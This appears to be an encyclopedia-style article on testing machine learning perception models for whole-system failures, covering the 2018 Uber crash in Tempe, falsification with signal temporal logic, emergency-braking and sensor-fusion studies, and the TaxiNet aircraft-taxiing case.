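# Adversarial testing of machine learning models for failures of the whole system

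## How a model's error becomes a system failure

Adversarial testing of a machine learning model is a deliberate search for inputs that cause the model to make errors. A machine learning model is a program that engineers fit to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. An image classifier, for instance, learns from labelled pictures to label new ones as "pedestrian" or "bicycle". In much of the research on adversarial testing, researchers test the model by itself and count any wrong label as a failure.

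A deployed model is usually part of a larger system, such as a car, an aircraft, or an office assistant with access to someone's email. Many of the model's errors do no harm because later software ignores them, a person corrects them, or nothing depends on the answer. A few do a great deal of harm. Testing for failures of the whole system means looking for those few errors, using what engineers know about where the model runs and what the larger system has to do.

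### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test car of Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, a Volvo XC90 controlled by Uber's automated driving system, hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's logs. The radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet away. The software never labelled her a pedestrian. It first labelled her "vehicle", then "other" (an unknown object), then "vehicle" again. The label alternated between those two for about a second before changing to "bicycle", then "other" and, 1.2 seconds before impact, "bicycle" again.

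The wrong labels mattered because of how the prediction software used them. A car has to avoid a bicycle as well as a person, so mislabeling the woman need not have caused a failure by itself. Uber's program predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and a typical goal for its class (a vehicle in a lane continues along the lane). Whenever the label changed, the program discarded the earlier positions. It gave an object labeled "other" no goal and treated it as stationary. So for about four seconds, the program alternated between predicting that the walking woman would stay still and predicting that she would travel along the next lane as a vehicle or bicycle. Neither prediction crossed the car's path. A steady "pedestrian" label might have been enough to predict her crossing. The program did not assign a goal of crossing to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, but it could predict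 a crossing from their measured velocity as long as the label stayed the same.

With 1.2 seconds left before impact, the program finally predicted that the pedestrian would be in front of the car, but Uber's design then delayed the braking. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the program held off braking for one second to check the hazard or let the human operator take control. Uber had added this pause, called "action suppression", because it worried about violent braking for hazards that did not exist. After the pause, the program would brake hard only if braking within those limits could still prevent the collision. It no longer could, so the car sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown 0.2 seconds before it struck her at 39 mph.

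Simple arithmetic on the recorded speeds suggests that the pause did less harm than the changing labels, because most of the useful time passed while the labels were changing. When the program recognised the emergency, the car had about 22 metres left. Immediate braking within Uber's limits would have reduced the impact speed only to about 35 mph, because at 5 m/s³ the brakes need 1.4 seconds to reach the cap of 7 m/s². With the limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted later, and the same cap, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph.

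Two safeguards remained, but neither prevented the collision. Volvo had fitted the car with automatic emergency braking, but Uber's setup switched it off whenever Uber's system was driving, partly because the two sets of radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variants of the woman's movements, assuming perfect sensors, and found that its braking system would have avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for five of the last six seconds. NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and poor oversight of its operators among the contributing factors. The misclassifications do not appear in the statement of probable cause. The investigators assumed that a system under development would misclassify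 objects, and faulted Uber for not planning for those errors.

Uber mostly changed the parts around the classifier. The new software keeps an object's earlier positions when its label changes, allows for pedestrians who cross mid-block, brakes without the one-second pause, and brakes even when it can only make a crash less severe. Volvo's own emergency braking now stays on. Uber then re-ran the crash in simulation with software from September 2018, and the simulated car began to brake more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and did not hit the pedestrian. The newer software also labelled her correctly 4.5 seconds before impact, so the simulation doesn't show whether the repaired system would have avoided her despite the original labelling errors. Testing that would have required a run with the old labels and the new path prediction.

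The crash also illustrates the field's terms. The *component* is the machine learning model under test, here the classifier. The *system* is the model together with the software, hardware and people that act on its output, which in Tempe were the path prediction, the brakes and the operator in the driver's seat. The *environment* is everything outside the system that it senses or acts on, such as the road, the street lighting, the woman and her bicycle. Labelling her a vehicle was a *component error*, a wrong output from the model regardless of its consequences. A *system specification* is a checkable statement of what the whole system must do or avoid, and a run that violates it is a *system-level failure*. The crash was such a failure under any reasonable rule against hitting people. If the classifier had switched between "vehicle" and "other" in the same way for a van parked at the kerb,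 that would have been a *benign error*, one that doesn't lead to a system-level failure.

*Fault localisation* means finding which part of the system caused a failure. The NTSB did this by hand and found causes ranging from the operator's phone use to the company's safety culture, so a failed test may not point to a single broken part.

A test runs in *closed loop* when the model's outputs change its next inputs. If an early correct label had slowed the car, every later scan would have come from a different place at a different speed, and replaying the recorded sensor data cannot reproduce those scans. The *operational design domain* is the set of conditions under which a system is meant to work. Uber allowed its system to drive in Tempe at up to 45 mph, on mapped urban and rural roads but not highways, by day or night, in any weather except heavy rain and snow. The crash happened well inside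 that domain, on a dry, lit 45 mph road at ten in the evening. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times before the crash, and operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks. Limiting the domain and driving the route so often had not led Uber to fix the weakness, which is a good part of the case for deliberately searching for failures.

### From wrong labels to broken requirements

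The usual starting point for such a search is the adversarial example, an input that somebody has altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, give a definition general enough to cover most versions in the literature. Start from an input *x*. An adversarial example is another input *x\** that meets three conditions:

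- it is admissible, meaning that it belongs to a set of inputs that the tester allows;
- its distance from *x*, by some chosen measure, stays within a bound α;
- it changes the model's behaviour by at least a chosen amount β.

For a picture, admissible may mean only that every pixel keeps a valid brightness value, and the distance may be the overall size of the change to the pixels. The third condition can require any wrong label or one particular wrong label. *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning* (Dreossi, Jha and Seshia, 2018) gives the example of an attacker who wants a classifier to read a stop sign as a yield sign. An attack program looks either for the smallest change that meets the third condition or for the change within a fixed bound that causes the largest error.

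All three conditions concern the model and its input. The definition doesn't include the car, so a misread sign two streets away counts as much as one at the junction ahead.

The journal version of *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning*, by Seshia, Jha and Dreossi, defines the search for adversarial inputs in terms of the whole system. It writes *S* for the full system, *C* for the machine learning model inside it, *E* for the environment, *S‖E* for the system and environment running together in closed loop, and Φ for the system specification. The task is to find a modification δ, from a space Δ of meaningful modifications, such that *C* misclassifies the modified input *x* + δ and this misclassification causes *S‖E* to violate Φ. The plus sign is loose notation, since δ can be a change such as moving a parked car half a metre to the left and producing the picture again. Δ limits the search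 in place of a bound on pixel distance. A car that crashes because its brakes are weak, with every label correct, does not meet the definition, although its makers would want to know about the crash.

A concrete case that violates the specification is a *counterexample*, and an automated search for counterexamples is *falsification*. A search that finds no counterexamples does not prove that the system is safe, because it may have covered the wrong cases or stopped too early.

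A modification is meaningful if somebody can describe it in the application's terms. *Semantic parameters* are quantities expressed in those terms, such as the time of day or the distance to the car ahead, as opposed to single pixels. Varying these parameters instead of pixels also makes the search far smaller. Seshia and colleagues count 256 to the power of 1,000 × 600 × 3 possible colour images at a modest resolution, a number with more than four million digits, whereas a scene with one other car may need only the car's position and the brightness of the light.

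Their programme has four proposals. Testers should change inputs in ways that could arise in the application, such as moving the vehicles in a three-dimensional scene. They should also specify what the whole system must do and look for model errors that make it fail. Engineers should train the model with a loss function (the measure of error that training reduces) that accounts for harm to the system and the model's confidence. They should also add the failures this search finds to the training data. The authors tried these ideas on an emergency brake with an image classifier. Retraining gave mixed results, so support for the first two proposals does not establish the other two.

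Contrary to common practice in the field, they argue that robustness to pixel-level changes is unnecessary where the resulting errors lead to no system-level failure, and that a developer with limited computing power, as in a small embedded device, should use it on the errors that matter. This is hard to dispute as a conditional statement, but it is difficult to know that the condition holds, because whether an error is benign depends on the system, environment and specification. The changing labels in Uber's system would have been far less dangerous if the system had kept its tracking history. Conversely, replacing a cautious controller with a quicker one may make previously benign errors cause collisions, even if the model stays the same. The specification can also be too narrow. If it covers only collisions, phantom obstacles count as benign, yet Uber held back the brakes because it feared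 braking for them.

Another objection, from security researchers, is that a real attacker need not stay within natural modifications. An attacker who can put a sticker on a sign or tamper with the camera's signal will use whatever pattern works, and a model that handles every plausible change in lighting may still fail on it. Seshia and colleagues accept that arbitrary modifications deserve attention for security, but they give semantic modifications priority.

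That reply is reasonable for a developer who worries mainly about chance failures, but weak for one who faces attackers. The objection applies only to the choice of Δ, however, which is separate from the choice of Φ. A tester can widen Δ to include everything an attacker could do physically or digitally and still check whether the whole system fails. If a deceptive sticker causes a car's classifier to make an error for a tenth of a second, but the car still stops in time, the attack has achieved little.

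### A requirement as a formula

Falsification needs a specification that a program can check. Engineers often write it in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about measured quantities over time. Its basic statements are inequalities, such as "the distance is at least 2 metres". It joins them with "not", "and" and "until", where "A until B" means that B becomes true at some moment within a stated interval and A holds up to then. Two more words follow from these. "Eventually B" is "true until B", and "always A" means that "not A" never happens. For their emergency brake, Seshia and colleagues write the requirement as

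G(0,T) (‖x_ego − x_obs‖ ≥ 2)

where G stands for "always", 0 and T are the start and end of the run, and the expression between the bars is the distance in metres between the car and the obstacle.

A run either satisfies this formula or violates it. For a search that is thin information, since a thousand safe runs all look alike. Signal temporal logic therefore has a second reading, which gives each run a *robustness value*: a number that is positive if the run satisfies the specification and negative if it violates it, and whose size is the margin. The rules are short. An inequality gets its margin, here the distance minus 2. "Not" flips the sign. "And" takes the smaller of two values and "or" the larger. "Always" takes the smallest value over the whole interval, and "eventually" the largest. ("Until" combines these: for each moment at which B might come true, take the smaller of B's value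 then and A's lowest value up to then, and keep the best result.)

In these two invented runs, a car approaches another car and brakes, with one measurement a second. The classifier recognises the car ahead slightly later in run B than in run A.

| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A: distance (m) | 12 | 7 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 4 |
| Run A: distance − 2 | 10 | 5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
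| Run B: distance (m) | 12 | 7 | 3 | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| Run B: distance − 2 | 10 | 5 | 1 | −0.8 | 0.8 |

"Always" picks the smallest margin in each run. Run A scores 0.5, so it satisfies the requirement by 0.5 metres. Run B scores −0.8, so it violates the requirement by 0.8 metres, and its recovery in the last second does not change the score. With "eventually" in place of "always", both runs would score 10, because "eventually" picks the largest margin.

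The value lets a search program distinguish a near miss from a comfortable pass. The program simulates a run, records the value, changes the light or the position of the other car, and keeps the changes that lower the value. When the value drops below zero, the program has found a counterexample.

The number reflects only the worst instant, so a car that spends one second at 1.2 metres scores the same as a car that spends ten seconds there. It also leaves out any dip between two measurements. When a formula joins a distance condition and a speed condition with "and", which margin is smaller depends on the units, so someone has to decide how many metres are worth one metre per second before the search can start. A high score also doesn't mean that the formula was a good one. A car that never leaves the garage can score highly on "always at least 2 metres", so a usable specification also has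 to require the car to do something, such as reach the next junction within a minute.

### Where the requirements come from

Some specifications, such as the 2-metre rule, come straight from a list of engineering requirements, but the choice of 2 metres is a judgement. At 45 mph a car covers that distance in a tenth of a second, so the rule suits a car that is coming to a stop much better than one in moving traffic.

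Traffic law is another source of requirements, and parts of it translate easily. The speed limit on the road in Tempe becomes "always, speed at most 45 mph". But Arizona also requires drivers to exercise "due care" to avoid hitting any pedestrian, which can't be written as an inequality until somebody puts numbers to it. Arizona law also requires people who cross outside a crosswalk to yield to vehicles. A tester who assumed that pedestrians obey this rule, and required the car to avoid only those who do, would have recorded the Tempe crash as a pass.

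Hazard analysis works backwards from harm. Engineers list the harms that the system could do, identify the circumstances that could cause them, and turn the result into things to test. For road vehicles, the main guidance on hazards of this sort is ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), from the International Organization for Standardization. It addresses unreasonable risk from "functional insufficiencies", which are gaps in what the designers specified or shortfalls in how well the electronics and software perform. BSI, the British standards body, describes the standard in *Driving safety forward* as covering hazardous behaviour in the absence of faults. The Tempe crash fits that description, because the car's system reported no sensor or system failure on the trip and the software did what its designers had built it to do.

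The standard pairs each insufficiency with its *triggering conditions*, the circumstances in a driving scene that cause the insufficiency to produce hazardous behaviour. In Tempe, the insufficiency was a path prediction that discarded an object's tracking history whenever its label changed. The triggering condition was a person walking a bicycle across the road mid-block, whose label kept changing, and neither was dangerous alone. Triggering conditions are close to what Seshia and colleagues look for in their space of meaningful modifications, and a falsification tool is one way to find conditions that nobody thought to list. The ISO standard excludes deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use, a limit that recalls the security objection.

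The remedies in the ISO standard go well beyond the model. They include changes to the system, restrictions on its function, handing over authority, and measures against foreseeable misuse. Uber's response included elements of most of these. It rewrote the software, went back to two people in each car, installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the person in the driver's seat looks away for several seconds, and confined its tests to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph.

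## Emergency braking with an image classifier

A wrong label makes an emergency brake fail only at certain speeds and distances, so a tester has to search combinations of pictures and driving situations. *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) splits this large search into two smaller ones. Its method, *compositional falsification*, analyses the car and the image classifier separately, then checks the combined result in a full simulation. The paper tests the method on a simulated car with an automatic emergency brake.

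### The simulated car

The car has a radar and a camera. The radar measures the distance to anything within 30 metres. Beyond that, the brake controller depends on an image classifier, which labels each camera picture as containing a car or not.

The controller estimates the time to a collision from the speeds and the distance, then chooses one of four modes. In safe mode it does nothing. In warning mode it leaves the braking to the driver, and if the driver doesn't brake, it changes to braking mode and slows the car itself. In the fourth mode, used once a crash is unavoidable, it brakes fully to limit the damage. If the classifier detects a car more than 30 metres away, the controller enters warning mode early; otherwise it has no information about the car until the radar detects it at 30 metres.

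Each run starts at a speed between 0 and 40 mph and a distance between 0 and 60 metres from a stationary car. The requirement is that the distance always stays above zero, meaning the cars never touch.

Speed and distance form a two-dimensional space, which a simulator can cover with a modest number of runs. The third input is the picture, which could be any colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels. There are far too many such images to test them all, and sampling them at random doesn't help, because nearly all of them are coloured noise and a tester might never get one that shows a road.

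### Two imaginary classifiers

Dreossi and colleagues avoid most of the pictures by first working out where the classifier's answer matters. The procedure has five steps:

1. Replace the classifier with an imaginary one that is always right. Simulate the car over the map of speeds and distances, and record the set U⁺ of starting points from which it avoids a collision.
2. Do the same with an imaginary classifier that is always wrong, and record the safe set U⁻.
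3. Subtract the second set from the first. The remainder, U⁺ \ U⁻, is the *region of uncertainty*: the starting points from which the car is safe with a perfect classifier and crashes with an always-wrong one.
4. Search the pictures that belong to this region for ones that the real classifier gets wrong.
5. Put the real classifier back and simulate the car with each error found. A negative robustness value means a counterexample. If there is none, revise the region and repeat until one turns up or the time runs out.

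The imaginary classifier's output depends only on whether there is a car ahead, so steps 1 and 2 need no pictures and therefore little computation. Breach, a falsification program from the same group at Berkeley, runs the simulations.

The subtraction divides the map into three parts. From starting points outside U⁺, such as 40 mph at 5 metres, the car crashes even with perfect labels, so a better classifier cannot help. The algorithm still reports these points because they violate the requirement. From points in U⁻, the car is safe even if the classifier never detects anything, for instance because the car is moving slowly enough for the radar to warn it in time. A wrong label can decide the outcome only in the remaining region, which is inside U⁺ but outside U⁻. This region excludes starting points closer than 30 metres, because the classifier does not affect braking there.

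Seshia and colleagues describe the region as containing every situation in which a malfunctioning classifier could cause a failure. That is true only if constant errors are the most dangerous kind. They probably are for this brake, since an extra detection can only start the warning earlier. In Tempe, however, the changing labels did more harm than one steady wrong label might have done. A situation that is safe under constant errors but dangerous under alternating ones would fall outside the region, and step 4 would never examine it.

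### Searching the pictures

For the image search, Dreossi and colleagues used a picture of a two-lane desert road with one car on it and varied three semantic parameters: the car's lateral position, its distance and the brightness. Each parameter runs from 0 to 1, so every picture is a point in a cube. The car is on the left, close and in dim light at (0, 0, 0), and on the right, far away and in bright light at (1, 1, 1).

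They then had to choose points in the cube. Random points leave gaps and clumps, and a small cluster of errors can sit in a gap. *Low-discrepancy sampling* spreads the points more evenly. For a set of m points, the discrepancy is the largest value, over all boxes B inside the cube, of

| (number of points in B) / m − volume of B |

In a well-spread set, a box that fills a tenth of the cube holds about a tenth of the points.

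The Halton sequence is one recipe for such a set. Each parameter gets its own prime number as a base. To find the sixth point, write 6 in each base, reverse the digits and put them after the point. In base 2, 6 is 110, which becomes 0.011, or 1/4 + 1/8 = 0.375. In base 3 it is 20, which becomes 0.02, or 2/9. In base 5 it is 11, which becomes 0.11, or 1/5 + 1/25 = 0.24. The first six points are:

| Point | Lateral position (base 2) | Distance (base 3) | Brightness (base 5) | Distance in metres |
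|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.200 | 67 |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.667 | 0.400 | 133 |
| 3 | 0.750 | 0.111 | 0.600 | 22 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.444 | 0.800 | 89 |
| 5 | 0.625 | 0.778 | 0.040 | 156 |
| 6 | 0.375 | 0.222 | 0.240 | 44 |

The last column takes the full range to be 200 metres, because Dreossi and colleagues equate 40 metres with 0.2 and 56 metres with 0.28.

*Paracosm* (2019), which presents a language and tool for testing automated driving, provides some evidence that spacing tests evenly helps. In its pedestrian-crossing experiment, Halton points exposed more failures than random ones, especially when there were few tests. Even spacing does not use the results of earlier tests, unlike the adaptive sampling that other researchers later used on a taxiing aircraft.

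Dreossi and colleagues tested two neural networks, AlexNet and Inception-v3, both trained to classify images on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For each network, they took 1,000 points from a lattice, another low-discrepancy set, generated the corresponding pictures and recorded whether the network detected the car. By interpolating between these results, they built a simple function that predicts the network's output anywhere in the cube. Their general procedure compares such a function with the network at new points and adds samples until the two differ rarely enough. The procedure is not guaranteed to end, but in their experience it always did.

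On 300 random test pictures, the approximation disagreed with AlexNet on 26 (an error rate of 0.0867) and with Inception-v3 on 52 (0.1733). These rates measure how well the approximation imitates each network, not the network's own accuracy. Inception-v3 detected the car in more of the pictures than AlexNet did. An approximation that is wrong for about one picture in six is good enough to suggest where to look, but step 5 has to run the real network to check whether it fails there.

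The approximation also made the errors easy to map. AlexNet tended to recognise the car when it was in a lane and to miss it in the middle of the road. Dreossi and colleagues suspect that AlexNet's training photographs contained too few cars in that position. Inception-v3 made an error at (0.1933, 0.0244, 0.4589) that was surrounded by correct answers.

The 1,000 samples covered the whole cube, however, and on the scale above, distances of 30 to 60 metres span only 0.15 to 0.30. About 850 of the pictures therefore showed cars at distances irrelevant to the braking test. The search could have been much smaller if it had been limited to the region of uncertainty, but this demonstration used the region mainly to pick out relevant errors afterwards.

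### Which errors caused collisions

Dreossi and colleagues chose starting points in the region of uncertainty, matched them with pictures that AlexNet was likely to get wrong, and ran the simulation. The results they report are:

| Starting speed and distance | Picture (lateral, distance, brightness) | Robustness value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph, 40 m | (0.5, 0.2, 0.2) | −24.60 | collision |
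| 27 mph, 45 m | (0.5, 0.225, 0.2) | −23.86 | collision |
| 27 mph, 45 m | (1.0, 0.225, 0.2) | 9.09 | no collision |
| 31 mph, 56 m | (0.5, 0.28, 0.2) | −24.38 | collision |
| 31 mph, 56 m | (0.0, 0.28, 0.2) | 12.41 | no collision |
| 28 mph, 50 m | not given | 9.93 | benign |
| 24 mph, 35 m | not given | 7.40 | benign |
| 25 mph, 45 m | not given | 7.67 | benign |

The pairs of runs from 27 and 31 mph are the most convincing evidence in the study. When the simulated car starts at 27 mph and 45 metres away, it crashes if the other car stands in the middle of the road. If the other car stands at the right-hand edge, where AlexNet detects it, the simulated car stops about 9 metres short. The simulation measures only the distance along the road, so moving the other car sideways changes only the picture. The missed detection must therefore have caused the crash.

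The three benign runs are harder to interpret. In the region of uncertainty, a classifier that never detected the car would, by definition, cause a crash. The search is meant to pick points in this region. If these three points are in it, AlexNet must have detected the car for at least part of each run. Without the pictures, a reader can't tell whether it made a harmless error or no error.

Inception-v3's isolated error is more clearly benign. It occurs at a distance of 4.88 metres, well inside the radar's range, where the controller doesn't use the classifier. From that distance the simulated car crashes at any starting speed from 4 to 40 mph, with or without the error, so correcting the label wouldn't prevent any collisions. The study reports no collision caused by Inception-v3. In their later account, Seshia and colleagues show an Inception-v3 error with the other car close by and slightly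 on the wrong side of the road, and mark it as a potential hazard. If this is the same image, the simulation doesn't support that description.

The same numbers cast doubt on the simulated brakes. Stopping from 4 mph within 4.88 metres takes a deceleration of only 0.33 m/s², which a driver would hardly notice, yet the simulated car crashes. Stopping from 25 mph within the radar's 30 metres would take 2.1 m/s², less than a third of the limit in Uber's software. The robustness values near −24 also suggest that the simulated car kept going about 24 metres past the point of contact. The controller brakes either very late or very weakly. With ordinary brakes, much of the region of uncertainty would probably become safe, and AlexNet's dangerous errors would become benign without any change to AlexNet. The study shows convincingly that the method can separate dangerous errors from benign ones for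 a given car, but its list of dangerous errors shouldn't be applied to a real car.

### A network that detects cows

For the second study, Dreossi and colleagues used a driving simulator from Udacity, an online education company. The car follows a fixed route, and a small neural network labels each camera picture "cow" or "not cow". When the network detects a cow, the car brakes to a stop. The network was trained on 800 road pictures and reached 95% accuracy on another 200. The requirement was again that the car never touches the obstacle.

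This time they skipped the two imaginary classifiers and looked for errors directly. They moved the cow up to 4 metres to either side, turned it around and changed the amount of red in the picture, choosing the values with a Halton sequence and with a regular grid. Both searches found the same cluster of errors, and one also found an isolated error. When they ran the simulator with the pictures the network had misclassified, most led to a collision.

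An accuracy of 95% did not protect the car from crashing, because the errors were concentrated in particular positions and colours of the cow. The study is less informative about how to tell dangerous errors from benign ones, because the car had no radar to fall back on and would hit any cow that the network kept missing.

Seshia and colleagues later tried to repair the network by adding the pictures it had misclassified to its training data and retraining it. The retrained network classified about 92% of the validation pictures correctly. The car still hit the cow in the difficult positions, but at a lower speed because the network detected the cow earlier.

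They also tried a different loss function, which ignores a wrong answer if the network was only slightly more confident in it than in the right one, so that training would concentrate on confident mistakes. With a tolerance of 0.1, accuracy on the misclassified pictures rose from 11% to 89%, but accuracy on the original test pictures fell from 69% to 50%, no better than chance if the two labels are equally common. The networks' log loss, which measures how much confidence they place in the right answer, stayed between 0.68 and 0.70 throughout. A network that gives each label a probability of one half scores 0.69. These networks had hardly learned to tell a cow from an empty road, so the gain on the misclassified pictures is weak evidence for the new loss function. Seshia and colleagues call the result preliminary.

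### Limits of the method

The first study depends on a link between the picture and the physical situation that Dreossi and colleagues made by hand. They had to decide that a distance of 0.2 in the cube means 40 metres on the road. If that is wrong, the simulation combines a car at one distance with a picture of a car at another. A simulator that generates the pictures itself, like the one with the cow, removes this source of error.

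Three parameters also leave out most of what varies on a road, such as rain, shadows, the colour of the car ahead and other traffic. A thousand pictures cover three parameters as densely as a grid with ten values for each, but covering ten parameters at the same density would require ten billion pictures. Plain Halton sequences also become less even as parameters are added, because they use larger primes as bases and these produce points that line up. With bases 17 and 19, for example, the first 16 points lie on a straight line.

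Each braking run uses one picture to represent the whole approach. At 25 mph, a car takes 0.9 seconds to go from 40 to 30 metres from the obstacle, and a real camera would take a series of pictures in that time, each with the obstacle a little larger. A single error among them would barely delay the warning. AlexNet would have to miss the car in most of the pictures to cause the crash in the table, and the study doesn't establish that it would. The obstacle also stands still, so the runs don't cover situations such as a car cutting in.

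Finally, as with any falsification method, finding no collisions doesn't prove that the car is safe, since an isolated error can lie between two samples. Dreossi and colleagues think their scheme could eventually support a proof. That would require a tool that can prove the car safe with each imaginary classifier and a procedure that covers the whole region of uncertainty, neither of which they attempted.

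### Cars with several sensors

Dreossi and colleagues wrote that combining several sensors was one of the main obstacles to using their method on production cars. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues, 2019) addressed this by dropping the separate image search. The researchers simulated a car with a camera, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses), and varied the whole traffic scene in closed loop.

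In one scene simulated by Tuncali and colleagues, another car runs a red light while the car being tested turns left. They required that a sensor fault must not lead to a collision, because a search for collisions alone would find many useless cases in which a car was going too fast to avoid a crash. A run violates this requirement if the tested car fails to detect a visible object, or misjudges its position, for a set length of time and hits it shortly afterwards. Their program found a violation after 58 simulations, which took about two hours. They point out that a fault just before a crash may not have caused it.

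Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Multi-Sensor Fusion Errors in Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems*, tested directly for the cause of crashes in simulations of openpilot, a commercial driver-assistance system. Openpilot has a camera, a radar, and software that chooses which of the two to use. After each crash, the researchers repeated the run with an ideal version of that software, which always picks the sensor closer to the truth. If the car no longer crashed, they attributed the crash to the original software. This resembles the comparison with a perfect classifier in the emergency-brake study, except that the ideal software can use only what the sensors report. To make the comparison fair, they removed random delays from the simulation, and when they repeated 200 earlier runs unchanged, all 200 ended as before.

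They found more than 150 crashes of this kind. In one, a cyclist cut in 2.9 metres ahead of the car. The radar put him at 3.9 metres, but openpilot's default rule discards the radar's reading when the camera's confidence is below 50%, unless the car is moving slowly and the object is close. The car carried on and hit him. In the emergency-brake study, a similar error by the image classifier at a similar distance (4.88 metres) made no difference, because the radar took over at short range.

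Zhong and colleagues then wrote a new rule that gives more weight to the radar and tracks vehicles moving into the lane. It prevented 110 of 130 distinct crashes found with openpilot's default rule, and 27 of 52 found with another common method. They switched it on only for the last 2.5 seconds before each known crash, so the test doesn't show whether it would cause new crashes in other situations. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) extended such tests to sensor faults by injecting simulated camera and lidar faults into complete driving systems.

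*Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (Innes and Ramamoorthy, 2022) estimates how often a car with an automatic brake and a camera-based obstacle detector would crash, which none of these searches does. The method replaces the detector in the simulation with a model of its errors, so the simulation doesn't need realistic pictures, and concentrates the runs on errors likely to end in a failure. Correcting for that bias gives a failure probability from a feasible number of runs. The estimate can be only as accurate as the error model, which has to reproduce how the real detector's mistakes follow one another as the car approaches an obstacle.

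## An aircraft that taxis by camera

After a test exposes a failure, engineers still have to find its cause, change the system and test it again. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) did all of this for TaxiNet, an experimental system that uses a camera to steer an aircraft along a runway. Boeing developed TaxiNet for Assured Autonomy, a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The researchers came from Boeing and the Californian group that did the emergency-brake study.

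### From picture to steering angle

TaxiNet's camera sits on the right wing and faces forward. A neural network uses each picture to estimate the aircraft's distance to the left or right of the centreline (the *cross-track error*) and the angle between the aircraft's direction and the centreline (the *heading error*). A hand-written controller turns these estimates into a steering angle.

Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft always stays within 1.5 metres of the centreline. In the notation of the emergency-brake formula, with CTE for the cross-track error, this is

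G(0,30) (|CTE| ≤ 1.5)

for a run of 30 seconds. Many of the tests started the aircraft up to 8 metres off the centreline, where it would violate this rule at once. For those, Fremont and colleagues gave it 10 seconds to get within 1.5 metres and required it to stay there until the end:

F(0,10) G (|CTE| ≤ 1.5)

where F stands for "eventually". If the aircraft tracks the line from some moment in the first 10 seconds until the end, it also tracks it from second 10 to second 30, so this formula only checks those last 20 seconds. Its robustness value is 1.5 minus the largest offset in that period. An aircraft could leave the runway in the first few seconds, return and still pass, so it helps that the researchers also reported how often the aircraft left the runway.

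*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021), a later study of the same taxiing problem, gives a simple steering rule for a Cessna 208B Grand Caravan moving at 5 metres per second:

φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ

Here φ is the steering angle, p is the estimated cross-track error in metres and θ is the estimated heading error in degrees. This rule makes it easy to work out which network errors matter. If the network always overstates p by 1.5 metres, the aircraft settles on a line 1.5 metres to one side, at the limit of Boeing's requirement, because the controller stops turning only when the right-hand side of the equation is zero. A constant heading error of about 2.5 degrees has the same effect, because 0.44 × 2.5 is about 0.74 × 1.5. Errors that change sign from picture to picture would mostly cancel out, because the aircraft turns too slowly to follow them.

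### Describing the runway in Scenic

The researchers ran their tests in X-Plane, a flight simulator that draws the camera pictures and computes the aircraft's motion. They described the test conditions in Scenic, a programming language for scenes. A Scenic program lists what a scene contains and gives a probability distribution for everything that can vary, so each run of the program produces a new scene. The runway program, paraphrased, is:

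```
time of day   any time from 06:00 to 18:00, all equally likely
weather       2 chances in 3: no rain, any of 6 cloud types
              1 chance in 3:  25-100% rain, one of 3 rainy cloud types
aircraft      up to 8 m left or right of the centreline
              0 to 2,000 m along the runway
              turned up to 30 degrees left or right
```

The study varies six semantic parameters: time, cloud type, amount of rain, sideways position, distance along the runway and direction. The program links rain to cloud type so that it never produces rain under a clear sky. The researchers chose the starting positions so that the aircraft could always reach the centreline in 10 seconds. They also varied the position and appearance of a tyre mark on the runway at first, but stopped when early experiments showed that this had almost no effect.

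VerifAI, a toolkit from the same group, manages the tests. It takes a scene from the Scenic program, runs TaxiNet in it on the simulator for 30 seconds, computes the robustness value, and records the scene and the value in a table. The tester can have VerifAI draw scenes at random, space them evenly with a Halton sequence, or use an *active* method, which uses the results of earlier tests to choose new scenes.

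Scenic originally could not work with active methods because a program's probabilities were fixed. Fremont and colleagues therefore added *external parameters*, whose values come from VerifAI's search. A tester can now let Scenic pick the colours of two cars at realistic frequencies while a search algorithm chooses the distance between them.

Boeing didn't tell the Berkeley researchers which pictures it had used to train TaxiNet, so they didn't know where to expect gaps. After drawing conclusions from a first round of experiments, they learned the training settings, trained their own copy of the network and repeated the experiments. The results were qualitatively the same, and the published figures come from the second round.

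### What caused the failures

Failures were so common that random sampling was enough to find them, and explaining them was the harder task. In more than 4,000 runs, TaxiNet met the 10-second requirement only 55% of the time, and the aircraft left the runway in 9.1% of runs.

The researchers plotted the robustness value against each parameter. TaxiNet did well in the late morning but consistently badly in the early morning, which they attributed to dim light. The effect of clouds depended on the time of day. At 8 am, TaxiNet did much worse under dark stratus clouds than under a clear sky, but at 2 pm it did worse under the clear sky.

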